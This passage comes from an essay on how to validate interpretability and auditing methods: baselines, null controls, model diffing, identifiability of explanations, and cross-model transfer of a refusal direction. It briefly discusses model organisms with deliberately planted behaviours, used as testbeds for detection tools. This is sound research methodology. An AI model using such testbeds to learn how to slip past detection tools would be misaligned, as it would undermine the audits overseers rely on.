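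The competition would also benefit from a trivial baseline. The organisers promise that every type of model in the secret test will also appear in the public data, so an entrant could ignore the activations and predict each model's usual result. If half the models were robust on 80% of problems and the other half on 20%, these predictions would be right 80% of the time. The organisers plan to report results separately for each model, which would help expose this shortcut. The test's roughly 240 cases also come from only 30 problems, so they provide less information than 240 independent cases would. With independent cases, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% would be about 3 percentage points, but if all the models tended to fail on the same problems, it would be closer to 9.

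### Planted effects with a null version

*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) used both planted effects and null data to study whether language models' bias toward a combination of identities differs from what the separate identities would predict. Many audits flag a combination if its effect is larger than that of either identity alone. But suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the effects add up, a Muslim woman is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$ points from the baseline, so the audit flags the combination even though the two identities do not interact.

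Audits often test such a result by shuffling the identity labels. Shuffling removes the separate effects as well as any interaction, so it only tests whether identity matters at all. Testing for an interaction requires a null that keeps the separate effects. Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets of this kind from real models' answers, removing only the interactions. The usual rule with shuffled labels flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 combinations per dataset, all false positives. Their own method, which measures the distance from the sum of the separate effects, flagged an average of 0.09.

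They then planted interactions of known size. Their method found 84% of them, while the usual rule found 32% even with a corrected null. When they rounded the answers in the null version to the questionnaire's scale, their method produced at least one false positive in 20% of datasets, against a target of 5%, because rounding can itself create an interaction.

This study examines models' answers rather than their internal workings, but its design would suit model organisms. A null version could be a model fine-tuned in the same way, with the target behaviour removed from the data. Anything a tool reported as the planted behaviour in that model would be a false positive. Szablewski and colleagues ran a simpler check of this kind by scoring models for quirks the models did not have.

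Such controls are especially important for *model diffing*, the search for differences between two versions of a model. Barez and colleagues warn that dictionary methods can wrongly report a feature as unique to one version. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents an existing feature, and current methods cannot distinguish this from a new feature. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a dictionary method trained on both versions at once and reports few false positives, including under null conditions. However, its comparison with rival methods measures missed behaviours rather than false alarms, because it counts a method as unsuccessful if it finds no feature with a confirmed causal effect.

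An interpretability method should also beat a tool that never looks inside the model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model described differences in behaviour between models about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. This baseline is more complex than sorting by variance, but it shows that behavioural differences can be found without interpretability.

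### When several explanations fit

Even with a correct null and unfamiliar test cases, the evidence may not single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that answers questions about a network, such as what it would output if one activation had a different value. Its average error is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big],$$

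where $q$ is a question drawn from a chosen set and $D$ measures the difference between the two answers. The explanation is *identifiable* if only one candidate has the lowest possible error, apart from differences that don't matter. More data cannot help when two candidates give the same answers to every question in the set.

This can happen for two reasons. First, the tests may be too narrow. If the subject is always the first word in the test sentences, "the network tracks the subject" and "the network tracks the first word" fit equally well until someone tries a different word order. Second, the network may have several routes that can each produce the behaviour. Circuit-finding methods are prone to this second problem, and many incompatible circuits can remain even if researchers accept only the smallest faithful ones. New kinds of intervention can rule some of them out, but researchers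 may not know in advance which kind they need.

Someone who believes that a network implements one true algorithm still needs evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives. When the evidence doesn't distinguish them, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits.

Some claims hold despite this ambiguity. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits again or represented attention differently, networks with different training histories kept the same order of circuit size. In one network, removing the components that appeared only in circuits for proofs combining several rules lowered accuracy on those proofs but left accuracy on single-rule proofs largely intact. Knowing that a set of components matters for one task and not another is useful even if the full mechanism remains uncertain.

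### What a network allows that a patient does not

Neural networks are much easier to study than patients or cells. Researchers can copy a network, repeat a run with a single number changed, and record every activation, whereas MRI reconstruction has to estimate measurements that the scanner skipped. Causal discovery often cannot determine which of two variables is the cause, but in a transformer the order of the layers determines the direction of influence within a single pass. Null data are also easy to produce. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, some controls, such as randomly rotating the activations at one layer, take no more than one run of the model. Interpretability researchers therefore have less excuse than medical researchers for skipping a baseline.

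Access to one network does not show whether findings generalise to others. Ten thousand prompts given to one network are like ten thousand cells from one donor. That doesn't matter for a claim about that network, but a claim about a training method needs several separately trained networks, just as a claim about patients needs several patients.

Findings can sometimes carry over between networks. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) worked with 11 language models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. They took a direction in one model's activations that makes the model refuse requests, and used a linear map to translate that direction into another model's activations. When they fitted the map on ordinary questions, the translated direction had on average 54% of the effect of the second model's own refusal direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless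 prompts to the fitting data raised this to 102%, but a map fitted only on school mathematics problems gave 2%. Random directions had almost no effect.

Transfer therefore depended on whether the data used to fit the map included the kind of text the tool operates on. All of these were ordinary models, so the result doesn't show that a tool validated on a testbed would carry over in the same way. Researchers could test this by building a tool on a model organism, translating it, and trying it on a model that acquired a similar behaviour without anyone planting it.

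Interpretability compares least favourably with protein structure prediction. Once a laboratory has measured a protein, assessors can compare every prediction with the same set of atomic positions. No later measurement will settle which explanation of a language model is true, because researchers can already measure everything inside the model and still disagree about how to describe it. Later experiments can check only what an explanation predicts, such as the model's answers to new prompts or its response to a new intervention. A blind challenge could score those predictions if the organisers first decided which questions a good explanation has to answer.
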